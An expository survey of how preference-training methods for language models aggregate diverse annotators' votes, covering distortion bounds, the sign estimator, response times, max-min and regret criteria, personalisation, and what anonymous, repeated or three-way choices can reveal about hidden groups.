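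Standard preference training has weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is greater than K and at least about β when β is large. Their upper bound was K², or 5.5 in the illustration. Alipour and Goyal (2026) have since lowered it to 2K, or 4.69, in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*.

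Adding the usual penalty makes the worst case much worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially in β. Suppose annotators mostly compare responses A and B with a popular response C, and rarely with each other. Most people slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B, and its votes make B do slightly better than A against C. The reward model then scores B above A. A language model free to switch to C would serve almost everyone well. But if the starting model hardly ever produces C, the penalty prevents the switch and the model moves towards B, even though A has far higher average utility.

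This case requires a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the exponential loss can occur when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. They show that distortion has no upper limit if certain pairs of responses appear together unusually often. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

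Nash learning has a better worst case than standard training, but its result is not always better. When there are only two responses to choose from, it also follows the majority, so it would leave out the grant information just as standard training does.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the single reward model and change the training loss. When the differences between responses follow a normal distribution and utilities are linear in the responses' features, they show that the usual loss produces an average of people's preferences, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. This gives the least weight to people with the strongest preferences. Someone who picks a response 73% of the time has a variance of 0.20, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01.

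The *sign estimator* ignores how large the difference in scores is and checks only whether the order of the scores matches each vote. If Y is 1 when the annotator chooses the first response and 0 otherwise, training minimises the average of

−(2Y − 1) × sign[r(first) − r(second)].

Each vote that agrees with the scores contributes −1 and each that disagrees contributes +1. With enough data and a flexible model, the scores will agree with the majority on every pair where that is possible.

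Following the majority recovers the ranking of responses by average utility if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, meaning that for each person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Many standard economic models of varied preferences assume this symmetry. If two responses have equal average utility, symmetry makes their votes split evenly. Raising one response's average then tips the vote in its favour, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average. The estimator recovers only this ranking, not the size of the differences.

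The loss jumps from −1 to +1 where two scores cross, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. They tested the method on 200 people simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini from real Americans' survey answers. Each simulated person had preferences over 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on about 8%, although the simulated preferences did not exactly meet the symmetry condition. The conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one.

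The sign estimator would not fix the error in the grant example, because it assumes symmetric preferences and a small group with a strong need makes them far from symmetric. In that example, 80% of users are at −1 and 20% are at +10, and 58.5% of the votes go against the information. The method seems most useful where people differ in many small ways, as the simulated people did, and least useful for a hidden group like the one in the grant example.

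### Recording how long people take

The impossibility proof concerns choices alone, so one way around it is to also record how long each choice takes, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The paper uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. The evidence reaches the threshold faster, on average, when the preference is stronger. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

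Under this model, poorer students in the grant example would decide between four and five times as fast as richer ones on average. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted votes average to the population's mean difference in utility. Their estimator approaches that mean difference as the data grow, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes just one choice.

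The main version of the method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If poorer students were more careful, their slower choices would look like weaker preferences. Reading speed is also a problem when the options are long texts, although the researchers describe an adjustment for time not spent deciding. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. Standard sets of chatbot comparisons do not include response times, so nobody can yet apply the method to them.

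### When the average itself leaves people out

Even a perfect estimate of average utility can lead a system to sacrifice a small group. Suppose only 5% of the chatbot's users needed the grant. The average effect of the information would be

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45,

and a system that maximised average utility would leave it out, although each of those students loses ten times as much as anyone else gains. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving people who differ.

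The guarantee for Nash learning has the same gap, because it covers only the whole population's average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group on a list fixed in advance, including overlapping groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the paper's method had a distortion of 1.08 in the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method can give different groups different responses, but it needs each user's group memberships, both in training and in use.

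Knowing users' incomes would help the chatbot more than any better way of pooling votes. In the original example, giving the information to everyone yields an average of +1.2 units. Giving it only to the 20% who need it raises the average to +2.0 and leaves the other users no worse off.

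## Training for a majority and a minority at once

Developers often have no record of users' incomes, or of whatever else divides them, but they can try to infer the groups from which responses annotators prefer. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed fitting a separate reward model to each inferred group, then training one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

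In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They generated the preferences by rule. In 80% of the data the preferred review was the one a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. When they fitted a single reward model to all the data and used it to train GPT-2, the reviews became very positive but stayed longer than the minority wanted.

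A review can be both short and glowing, so the minority could have had short reviews without making the majority worse off. The pooled votes even slightly favour brevity. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority splits evenly and the minority picks the shorter one, so the shorter one gets 60% of the votes. Between two equally long reviews, the more positive one gets 90%. These shares correspond to differences of 0.4 and 2.2 in Bradley–Terry score, so a language model is rewarded much more for sounding positive than for being brief.

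### A lower bound on the minority's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on what a group loses, which they call an impossibility result. They measure how well a language model serves a group by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The group's loss is the difference on this measure between a model trained for that group alone and the shared model. The paper states that

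loss ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] × ε(1 − η) / D².

- η is the group's share of the feedback. The bound rises as the share falls.
- ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it compares how far this group and the others lie from a reference group, and the bound applies only if this group is the furthest away.
- β is the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty lets the language model move further towards the pooled reward, which raises the bound.
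- D is the largest size of the features that describe a response. The proof assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of these features.
- λ is small when some combination of features hardly varies in the data, and zero when it does not vary at all.
- L is 1 divided by the lowest probability the language model gives to any response.

The proof squares the distance between the group's reward and the pooled reward but mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η), which comes from that distance, unsquared. The corrected bound is smaller. With an 80/20 split, its last factor is 0.64ε²/D² for the minority and 0.04ε²/D² for the majority, so the minority's guaranteed loss is 16 times as large.

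The bound is little guide to the actual size of the loss, because a language model assigns almost no probability to some long responses. This makes L enormous and the bound close to zero.

It also does not show that a different shared model would serve the minority better, because it compares the shared model with one made for the minority alone. When two groups want different things, any shared model, including one trained by the paper's method, must serve at least one group worse than a model made for that group alone.

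### Inferring the groups

The method finds the groups by *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and fitting a model to each group:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For every annotator, the algorithm works out how probable each reward model makes that person's recorded choices. It assigns the annotator to the model that makes them most probable.
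3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose an annotator has made five choices, and that one reward model gives each of them a probability of 70% and another gives each 40%. The probabilities of all five are 0.168 and 0.010, so the annotator joins the first model's group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a softer version that splits each annotator between groups in proportion to these probabilities and the groups' estimated sizes. If the groups are equally large, this annotator counts 94% towards one and 6% towards the other. After a single choice the split would be only 64% to 36%, so the data must show which choices came from the same person. (Whether anonymous choices can reveal the groups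 at all is a separate problem.)

Once the reward models are ready, Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model in rounds. In each round, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty.

### What the experiments found

On the film reviews, this produced text that was both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues then tried a larger language model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They created three pairs of groups with opposite preferences. In one pair, one group preferred answers a schoolchild could follow, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. Both language models are small and old by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

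The algorithm sorted every simulated user into the correct group within four rounds. The test was easy because each user followed one of two opposite instructions and the algorithm was given the correct number of groups.

With ten schoolchild-level users for every PhD-level user, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained language model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

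| Group | Max-min training | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild level (majority) | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD level (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise (majority) | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly (majority) | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

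Max-min training beat the 10-to-1 version by 10 to 15 percentage points for all three minorities. But the paper describes fitting the group rewards to equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the advantage is 2 to 8 points. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The results therefore show clearly that an unbalanced sample hurts the minority, but they are weaker evidence that separate rewards help once the sample is balanced.

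*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of the reward-fitting step alone. It simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Fitting a separate reward model to each of three inferred clusters raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

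The pooled model was less accurate than a coin toss, so it was a weak baseline. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the others minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so the study tests conflict between groups more than the effect of their size. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers did not train a language model on the rewards.

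### Average, lowest reward or largest regret

Suppose a language model can write three kinds of film review, with the utilities below. A group's *regret* is the utility of its favourite response minus the utility of the response it gets.

| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average utility | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and glowing | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Short and positive | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 |
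| One flat sentence | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

Maximising the average selects the long review. Max-min, which maximises the lowest utility, selects the flat sentence. Minimising the largest regret selects the short positive review.

The max-min choice depends on where each group's utility scale has its zero, which no comparison can reveal. Adding 5 to all of the minority's utilities changes none of its choices, but the lowest utilities become 6, 7 and 5, so max-min now selects the short review. Adding 10 instead makes them 10, 7 and 5, and max-min selects the long one. Neither addition changes what the other two criteria select. In practice, separately fitted reward models can differ by any constant, so which group appears worst off depends partly on where the developer sets each model's zero.

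Shirali and colleagues reject max-min for this reason. By their theorem from the previous section, a rule that must rank responses the same way after any such addition can only be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. That also excludes Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities.

A weighted sum does not have to favour the majority. In the example, it selects the short review if the minority's weight is between one half and two-thirds, whatever constants one adds. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing the weights is a social and policy question and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the dispute to the older one between the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarianism and the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off.

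The theorem covers only rules that score a response by the groups' utilities for that response. Regret also depends on each group's favourite response, so minimising the largest regret falls outside the theorem and still passes the test of added constants. The weakness of minimising the largest regret is that adding a response can change the outcome even if the new response isn't chosen. Suppose the language model could also write a two-word review worth 0 to the majority and 10 to the minority. The largest regrets become 9 for the long review, 6 for the short one, 5 for the flat sentence and 10 for the new one, so the choice moves to the flat sentence. The average and max-min choices stay the same.

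All three criteria assume that a unit of utility means the same in both groups. The Bradley–Terry model sets that unit by how consistently people choose, so a group that chooses erratically will seem to have weaker preferences.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the regret criterion on simulated annotators from four countries, whose answers followed real opinion polls. The largest regret was 1.73 with the criterion and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. In a second test, with artificial personalities, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. They calculated regret from the groups and preferences that their own algorithm had inferred, so errors in that inference would also distort the regret figures. Fitting separate models did little for accuracy in the country data. Compared with ordinary DPO, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, and fell by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for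 Mexico.

Some methods compromise between serving the average and serving the worst-served group. *APPA* (2026) adjusts each group's weight during training according to how well the language model has served that group so far. On multiple-choice questions, this improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over simple averaging, and overall performance was usually higher than with max-min.

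### Keeping several models

A response is *Pareto-optimal* if no other response is better for one group without being worse for another. All three reviews in the table of utilities are Pareto-optimal. A review worth 6 to the majority and 3 to the minority would not be, because both groups prefer the short positive one.

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) look for a set of reward models or policies that covers these trade-offs, without knowing who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. Their algorithm starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded comparisons in a random order. It goes through the comparisons one by one, keeping only the candidates that rank the pair as the annotator did. If none do, it keeps them all. The candidate left at the end joins the next generation. The comparisons that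 come first have the most influence, so repeating this with new orders favours different kinds of candidate. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and starts again.

They prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal in this sense if the annotators make no errors. Real annotators do make errors, and a careless choice counts as one more objective to satisfy.

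On the jailbreak test described earlier, the jailbroken response had the higher average score across the whole set of models in 17.6% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Using a low percentile of the scores instead of the average reduced this to 15.0%, close to the 13.4% of the best distributional method. A developer using this approach still has to choose between groups later, by combining the models or deciding which one each user gets.

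### When the developer knows the groups

Account settings or a short questionnaire may reveal some of a user's groups. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can train separately for each. But people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with too little data to train on.

The groupwise method of Brodkey and colleagues avoids this by keeping one set of response probabilities for each group. It serves each user a weighted mixture of the sets for that user's groups, then uses the user's one comparison to update those sets and their weights. Max-min training maximizes the reward of the group with the lowest reward and may leave the others with far less than they could have had. The groupwise method compares each group's result with that of the best fixed mixture of responses for that group. Its guarantee is strongest when a group's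 members agree. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the method is allowed to serve it, the group's distortion (the best achievable average utility divided by the average delivered) approaches 1.

The coffee test from the previous section used ratings from 3,369 people and six overlapping groups, including groups based on age, coffee expertise and working from home. The method cut the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08, from 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees with equal probability, without any training, gave 1.12. Ordinary training raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off without it.

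In a second test, a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Distortion in the worst-served group was 1.07 for groupwise learning, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for equal probabilities. The advantage over no training was much larger than in the first test, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

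Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. A group that nobody thinks to list gets no guarantee of its own.

### Should each user get a different model?

Personalisation goes further by adapting to individuals. In the film example, giving each group its favourite review yields an average utility of 9.0, compared with 8.2 for the best shared review, and leaves no regret. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making the service worse for anyone else.

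Cost is a weaker objection to personalization than it once was. A developer can store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets from one graphics processor. A language model can also read a user's stated preferences along with the prompt, which requires no training.

The claim that nobody loses depends on identifying people correctly. If the system mistakes a minority user for a majority one, that user gets the long review, worth 1, instead of the flat sentence, worth 5. If it misidentifies more than a quarter of minority users, minority users as a group do worse on average than if everyone had received the short positive review. New users are the easiest to misidentify because they have no history.

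A system that identifies people well can also infer their health, finances or political views from preferences that seem harmless, and use what it knows to persuade or manipulate them. It may keep confirming what a user already believes, or satisfy current tastes so well that the user never reconsiders them. Gârbacea accepts these risks but argues that pooled training has a similar fault, because it pushes everyone towards the majority's norms.

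Gârbacea proposes limiting what a system may personalise. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely. Sensitive topics need safeguards, such as letting users inspect and correct their profiles, while factual accuracy and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. This division seems sensible for film reviews and explanations, where personalising an answer mostly affects the person who reads it.

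Training for a majority and a minority at once does not settle cases in which people have to share one result, such as a public statement or a policy on what content to allow. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the groups or help them agree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes work in which AI systems help groups deliberate and look for positions they can share.

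## What anonymous votes can reveal about hidden groups

The methods for inferring groups from annotators' choices work best with several choices from each person. A data set may instead contain only one anonymous comparison per person, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider close to common practice. A developer can then count how often each response wins, but the counts may fit a population with a hidden group just as well as they fit one without it.

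### Opposed groups that look like indifference

Chidambaram and colleagues assume each person scores a response by a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Let β be a person's list of weights and d the first response's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person chooses the first response with probability σ(β·d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has exactly opposite weights, −β. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the first response's share of the votes is

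½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½.

This holds for every pair of responses. If everyone were indifferent, all the weights would be zero and the votes on every pair would also split evenly, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish the two populations.

The problem also arises when the votes don't split evenly. If 70% of people have weights β and 30% have −β, the first response gets

0.7σ(β·d) + 0.3[1 − σ(β·d)] = 0.3 + 0.4σ(β·d).

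Anonymous votes between two responses can have the same expected totals whether or not some users have opposite preferences to the rest. Suppose a user with preference weights β votes for the first response with probability σ(β·d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference between the two responses' features. If 70% of users have weights β and 30% have weights −β, the first response gets an expected vote share of 0.7σ(β·d) + 0.3σ(−β·d), which equals 0.4σ(β·d) + 0.3. If 40% have weights β and the other 60% are indifferent, it gets 0.4σ(β·d) + 0.6 × ½, which is the same. A chatbot that gives users with weights β what they want would displease 30% of users in the first population and nobody in the second.

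With a single feature and a small d, the vote share is

½ + m₁d/4 − m₃d³/48 + …,

where m₁ is the population average of β and m₃ is the average of β³. The average of β², which is needed to calculate how widely people differ, does not appear.

### Choosing among three responses

Offering a third response brings the missing term back. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If one response differs by d from two identical alternatives, its share is

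1/3 + 2m₁d/9 + m₂d²/27 + …,

where m₂ is the average of β².

Suppose a chatbot can answer in a formal, neutral or casual style, with formality scores of 1, 0 and −1. People who like formality have β = 2, and people who dislike it have β = −2.

| Population | Formal beats neutral | Formal beats casual | Choose formal, neutral, casual from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% like formality, 50% dislike it | 50% | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |
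| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 70% like formality, 30% dislike it | 65% | 69% | 61%, 12%, 27% |
| 40% like formality, 60% indifferent | 65% | 69% | 55%, 25%, 21% |

Two-way votes cannot distinguish the first population from the second, or the third from the fourth. Three-way choices distinguish both pairs, mainly because people with strong tastes rarely choose the neutral answer.

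Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from econometrics that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. If enough people each pick their first choice from at least three options, those choices identify the whole distribution of β. Nobody has to rank the other options or give their name.

The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the options vary enough in all of them. One set of three answers would not be enough. The 44%, 12%, 44% split could also arise if everyone found the neutral answer dull and scored it 1.3 points below the other two. Assuming that rewards are linear in formality rules out that explanation here, but a developer who has left out a relevant feature could mistake a shared dislike for two opposed groups. Whether the result extends to non-linear rewards is an open question.

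Very extreme preferences must also be rare enough, as they are in most common distributions. Finally, a person's preferences must be unrelated to the prompts and responses that person sees. Assigning prompts to annotators at random meets this condition. Users who write their own prompts probably violate it, since a student who asks how to pay for college is more likely than other users to need information about grants.

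### A test with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who chose the phrase that best matched their personality. Two of the three personalities, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite weights, and the third made up the other 40%. Each person answered one question, choosing between either two or three phrases, and the researchers fitted latent groups to the answers. The table shows how often the best-matching fitted model predicted each personality's choices.

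| | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Fitted groups, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Fitted groups, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Models trained with the true groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly lowered accuracy for the third. Even for the opposed pair, they closed only a small part of the gap to models trained with the true groups. A choice among three phrases also gives more information about each person than a choice between two, which might explain some of the gain. Identifiability assumes unlimited data, and this experiment suggests that the amount needed in practice may be large.

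### Three explanations of an even split

Fitting groups makes sense only if the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines when the data can establish that. It considers one pair of responses, A and B, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. A person may prefer A, prefer B, or have no real preference, perhaps because the two seem equal or impossible to compare. If the form requires a choice, the paper assumes that a person with no preference picks A or B with equal probability.

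Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Some people waver, so let m be the average answer a given person would give. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ is the average preference, the mean of m across people.
- τ is the persistent disagreement, the variance of m between people.
- α is the share of answers that reflect no real preference.

The coin tosses cancel on average, so A's share of the votes is (1 + μ)/2. The votes therefore fix μ. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same votes are compatible with every combination of τ and α for which

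α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

An even split means that μ is 0, and τ and α can each be anything from 0 to 1, as long as they add up to at most 1. The three extreme cases differ greatly.

| | τ | α | Give the same answer twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

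A developer would want to treat these three worlds differently. In the first, the disagreement is noise, and averaging the votes harms nobody. In the second, the two halves should get different responses. In the third, the developer might ask a clearer question or leave the choice open. Any test that uses only the votes to distinguish two of these worlds must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

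### Asking the same person twice

We can identify τ from repeated answers. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be one person's answers to the same question on two occasions, each recorded as +1 or −1.

1. If the two answers are independent once we know the person, the average of Y₁Y₂ for that person is m × m = m².
2. Across the population, the average of Y₁Y₂ is therefore the average of m².
3. The average of each answer is μ. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = average of m² − μ² = τ.

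The forced coin tosses do not affect this, because each toss is independent and averages zero. An equivalent calculation subtracts the rate at which one person's two answers disagree from the higher rate at which two different people disagree. The difference is exactly τ/2.

In the earlier grant example, 20% of users badly need the information, and it gets 41.5% of all votes. Two different users would give the same answer 51% of the time, while one user asked twice would repeat their answer 69% of the time. τ is therefore about 0.34, which is clear evidence of lasting disagreement.

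But it does not show who disagrees or how strongly. The value of τ would be the same if half the users chose the information 12% of the time and the other half chose it 71% of the time. So a developer who knew μ and τ exactly would still not know that a fifth of users choose the information almost every time.

People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which breaks the independence assumed in step 1. Suppose a fraction r of second answers are copies of the first and the rest are fresh. The covariance becomes

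τ + r(1 − μ² − τ).

In the world where everyone wavers, τ is 0, but with r at 0.3 the covariance is 0.3, so memory would make pure noise look like a division between groups. Waiting longer before asking the second question should reduce copying, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which would make lasting disagreement look smaller.

### Letting people abstain

An abstain option identifies α more simply. If people use it exactly when they have no preference, the share who abstain is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is still μ. Abstentions cannot identify τ, because the first two worlds in the table produce none. A single "no preference" button also doesn't distinguish people who find the responses equally good from people who cannot compare them, but separate buttons would.

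Without an abstain option, even μ depends on the fair-coin assumption. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and, when forced to choose, pick the longer response three times in four. If the people who do have a preference split evenly, the longer response still wins 60% of the votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes no longer identify μ in this case.

Combining both kinds of extra data recovers all three quantities. To classify one pair of responses correctly with 95% confidence when τ and α are each 0.1 away from the developer's cutoffs, the guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated answers and 960 answers with an abstain option. This bound is cautious, and in simulations built to match the theory, with somewhat clearer cases, 512 votes and at most 64 answers of each extra kind were enough to choose reliably between averaging, personalising and asking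 again.

Even the smaller figures are for each pair of responses, and preference data sets often have only a few votes per pair. A developer would have to pool evidence across pairs, which again requires assumptions about how preferences on different questions are related.

### Linking two comparisons

Shirali and colleagues aim to make a language model's training follow average utility more closely, without identifying any groups. They need to know only that two comparisons came from the same person. The comparisons can be about different things, so no one has to answer the same question twice.

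Let D be the average difference in utility between two responses and V the variance of that difference between people. The vote share is approximately

σ(D) + ½σ″(D)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO in effect keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods, those that minimise an average loss over the data, cannot reliably estimate V from anonymous votes.

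Linked comparisons make it possible to estimate V. The researchers train a model to predict how often the same person gives two particular answers to two questions, then query it as if both questions were the same. If p is a person's probability of choosing the first response, this yields the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p leaves the variance of p, which Saravanan and colleagues write as τ/4. Dividing that variance by the square of the logistic curve's slope at D gives an estimate of V. This method removes the concern about memory, but the model has to extrapolate from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones.

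In a small simulation with three equally common types of user, average utility was highest for responses on either side of the middle. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle, while the corrected version favoured the two better regions. Increasing the correction beyond the theoretically recommended strength brought the result even closer to the ideal.

The correction is only partial because the formula leaves out everything about the distribution beyond its variance. In the grant example, the true average difference is +1.2, but the votes give a score difference of −0.34. If training starts with no preference between the two responses, the correction would move the difference to about −0.55, further from the truth. The formula works best when disagreement is mild or roughly symmetric.

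### Labels from every type of user

Shirali and colleagues can recover average utility exactly with much richer data, in which someone of each type labels every comparison. They assume that the types are equally common, and they keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours the first response equal the exponential of the types' summed utility differences, so these votes rank the responses by average utility.

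In the earlier example, where three types of people want summaries of different lengths, the medium summary narrowly beats the short one in ordinary votes even though its average utility is lower. All three types agree in only 9% of comparisons between the two, but the short summary wins 73% of those.

Discarding 91% of the labels wastes a lot of data, but it is hard to avoid. With more than three types, a loss function that trains the language model directly on such data can reliably reach the right answer only if it ignores every comparison with disagreement. The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an older language model, on comparisons relabelled by three simulated types. Agreement with the true average utility rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for the language model and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. For each comparison, the researchers drew new labels until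 all three types agreed, which a real project could not do.

A developer can use the disagreements by fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the scores. This requires knowing or inferring the types.

### Inferring a new person's preferences

A long enough record of one person's choices can make groups unnecessary. Chidambaram and colleagues show that sufficiently varied two-way comparisons determine a person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of weights in the reward model. The result also assumes that the person's probability of making each choice is known, while a single answer shows only which response they picked that time. For a realistic reward model, hardly anyone would answer enough questions.

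A model trained on many other people's choices may need fewer from each new person. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, a short list of someone's choices and have it predict the next one, without retraining it for each person.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer network can remain wrong about some new people even with unlimited examples. The network averages a person's choices and converts the average into preferences by a fixed linear rule, but the true relationship is curved. They describe this as a fundamental limit of two-way choices, but the proof covers only this network, and the result on varied comparisons shows that a person's choices can contain the necessary information.

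Like Echenique and colleagues, Sun and colleagues add response times as a remedy. They tested this with GPT-2 on 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, holding out a few participants as a new group. The table shows accuracy for that group.

| Examples given | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The input also included each participant's ratings of the foods, so the model did not have to infer their tastes from choices alone. The theory behind the remedy averages choices and response times over several people who share preferences, but a developer who could already identify such people would have solved much of the hidden-group problem. In simulated data, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 92.5% to 90.5%.

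### When information about users does not help

A developer could use what an account already contains, such as settings or saved instructions, instead of asking more questions. How much this helps depends on how closely that information is related to preferences. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses, each worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike delivers an average utility of ½. The system can deliver 1 if the account reveals the user's type, or ¾ if it relies on a label that is right three times in four.

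Brodkey and colleagues also prove that context unrelated to preferences cannot improve the worst-case guarantee on distortion. They start from the population that Gölz and colleagues used for the original bound, in which every comparison splits evenly although a small minority loves one special response. The proof then has three steps:

1. Make one version of this population for each response that could be the special one, and give every user a context that is independent of their preferences.
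2. Every vote is a fair coin toss in every version, whatever the context. The training data therefore look the same, and the system learns the same policy whichever response is special.
3. Because context is unrelated to preferences, varying the response by context delivers the same average utility as one fixed mixture of responses. With many responses, that mixture must give little weight to the special one in at least one version.

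The original limit therefore stands, even if the system can choose which pairs to show.

This limit applies only when each user makes a single two-way comparison. With the earlier figures, where 2.3% of people love the special response, that response would win 33.8% of three-way choices instead of 33.3%. Tens of thousands of these choices could reveal a difference that two-way votes never would. If a developer's account data is uninformative, changing the question is more useful than recording more data of the same kind about users.

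### What recording more costs

Three-way choices and abstentions don't require a developer to link a person's answers, so they add the least to what the developer knows about anyone. The main drawbacks are that three-way choices take annotators more time, since they have to read another response, and that abstentions leave fewer votes.

Repeated answers and linked comparisons require a code that ties one person's answers together. The code doesn't need to contain a name, and if a person gives both answers in one session, the developer can delete it afterwards. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers for only a small part of the data and using ordinary anonymous votes for the rest, which limits the expense and the number of people whose answers are linked.

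Shirali and colleagues note that inferring an individual's preferences takes a longer history, and that separate reward models take more resources to train and store. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

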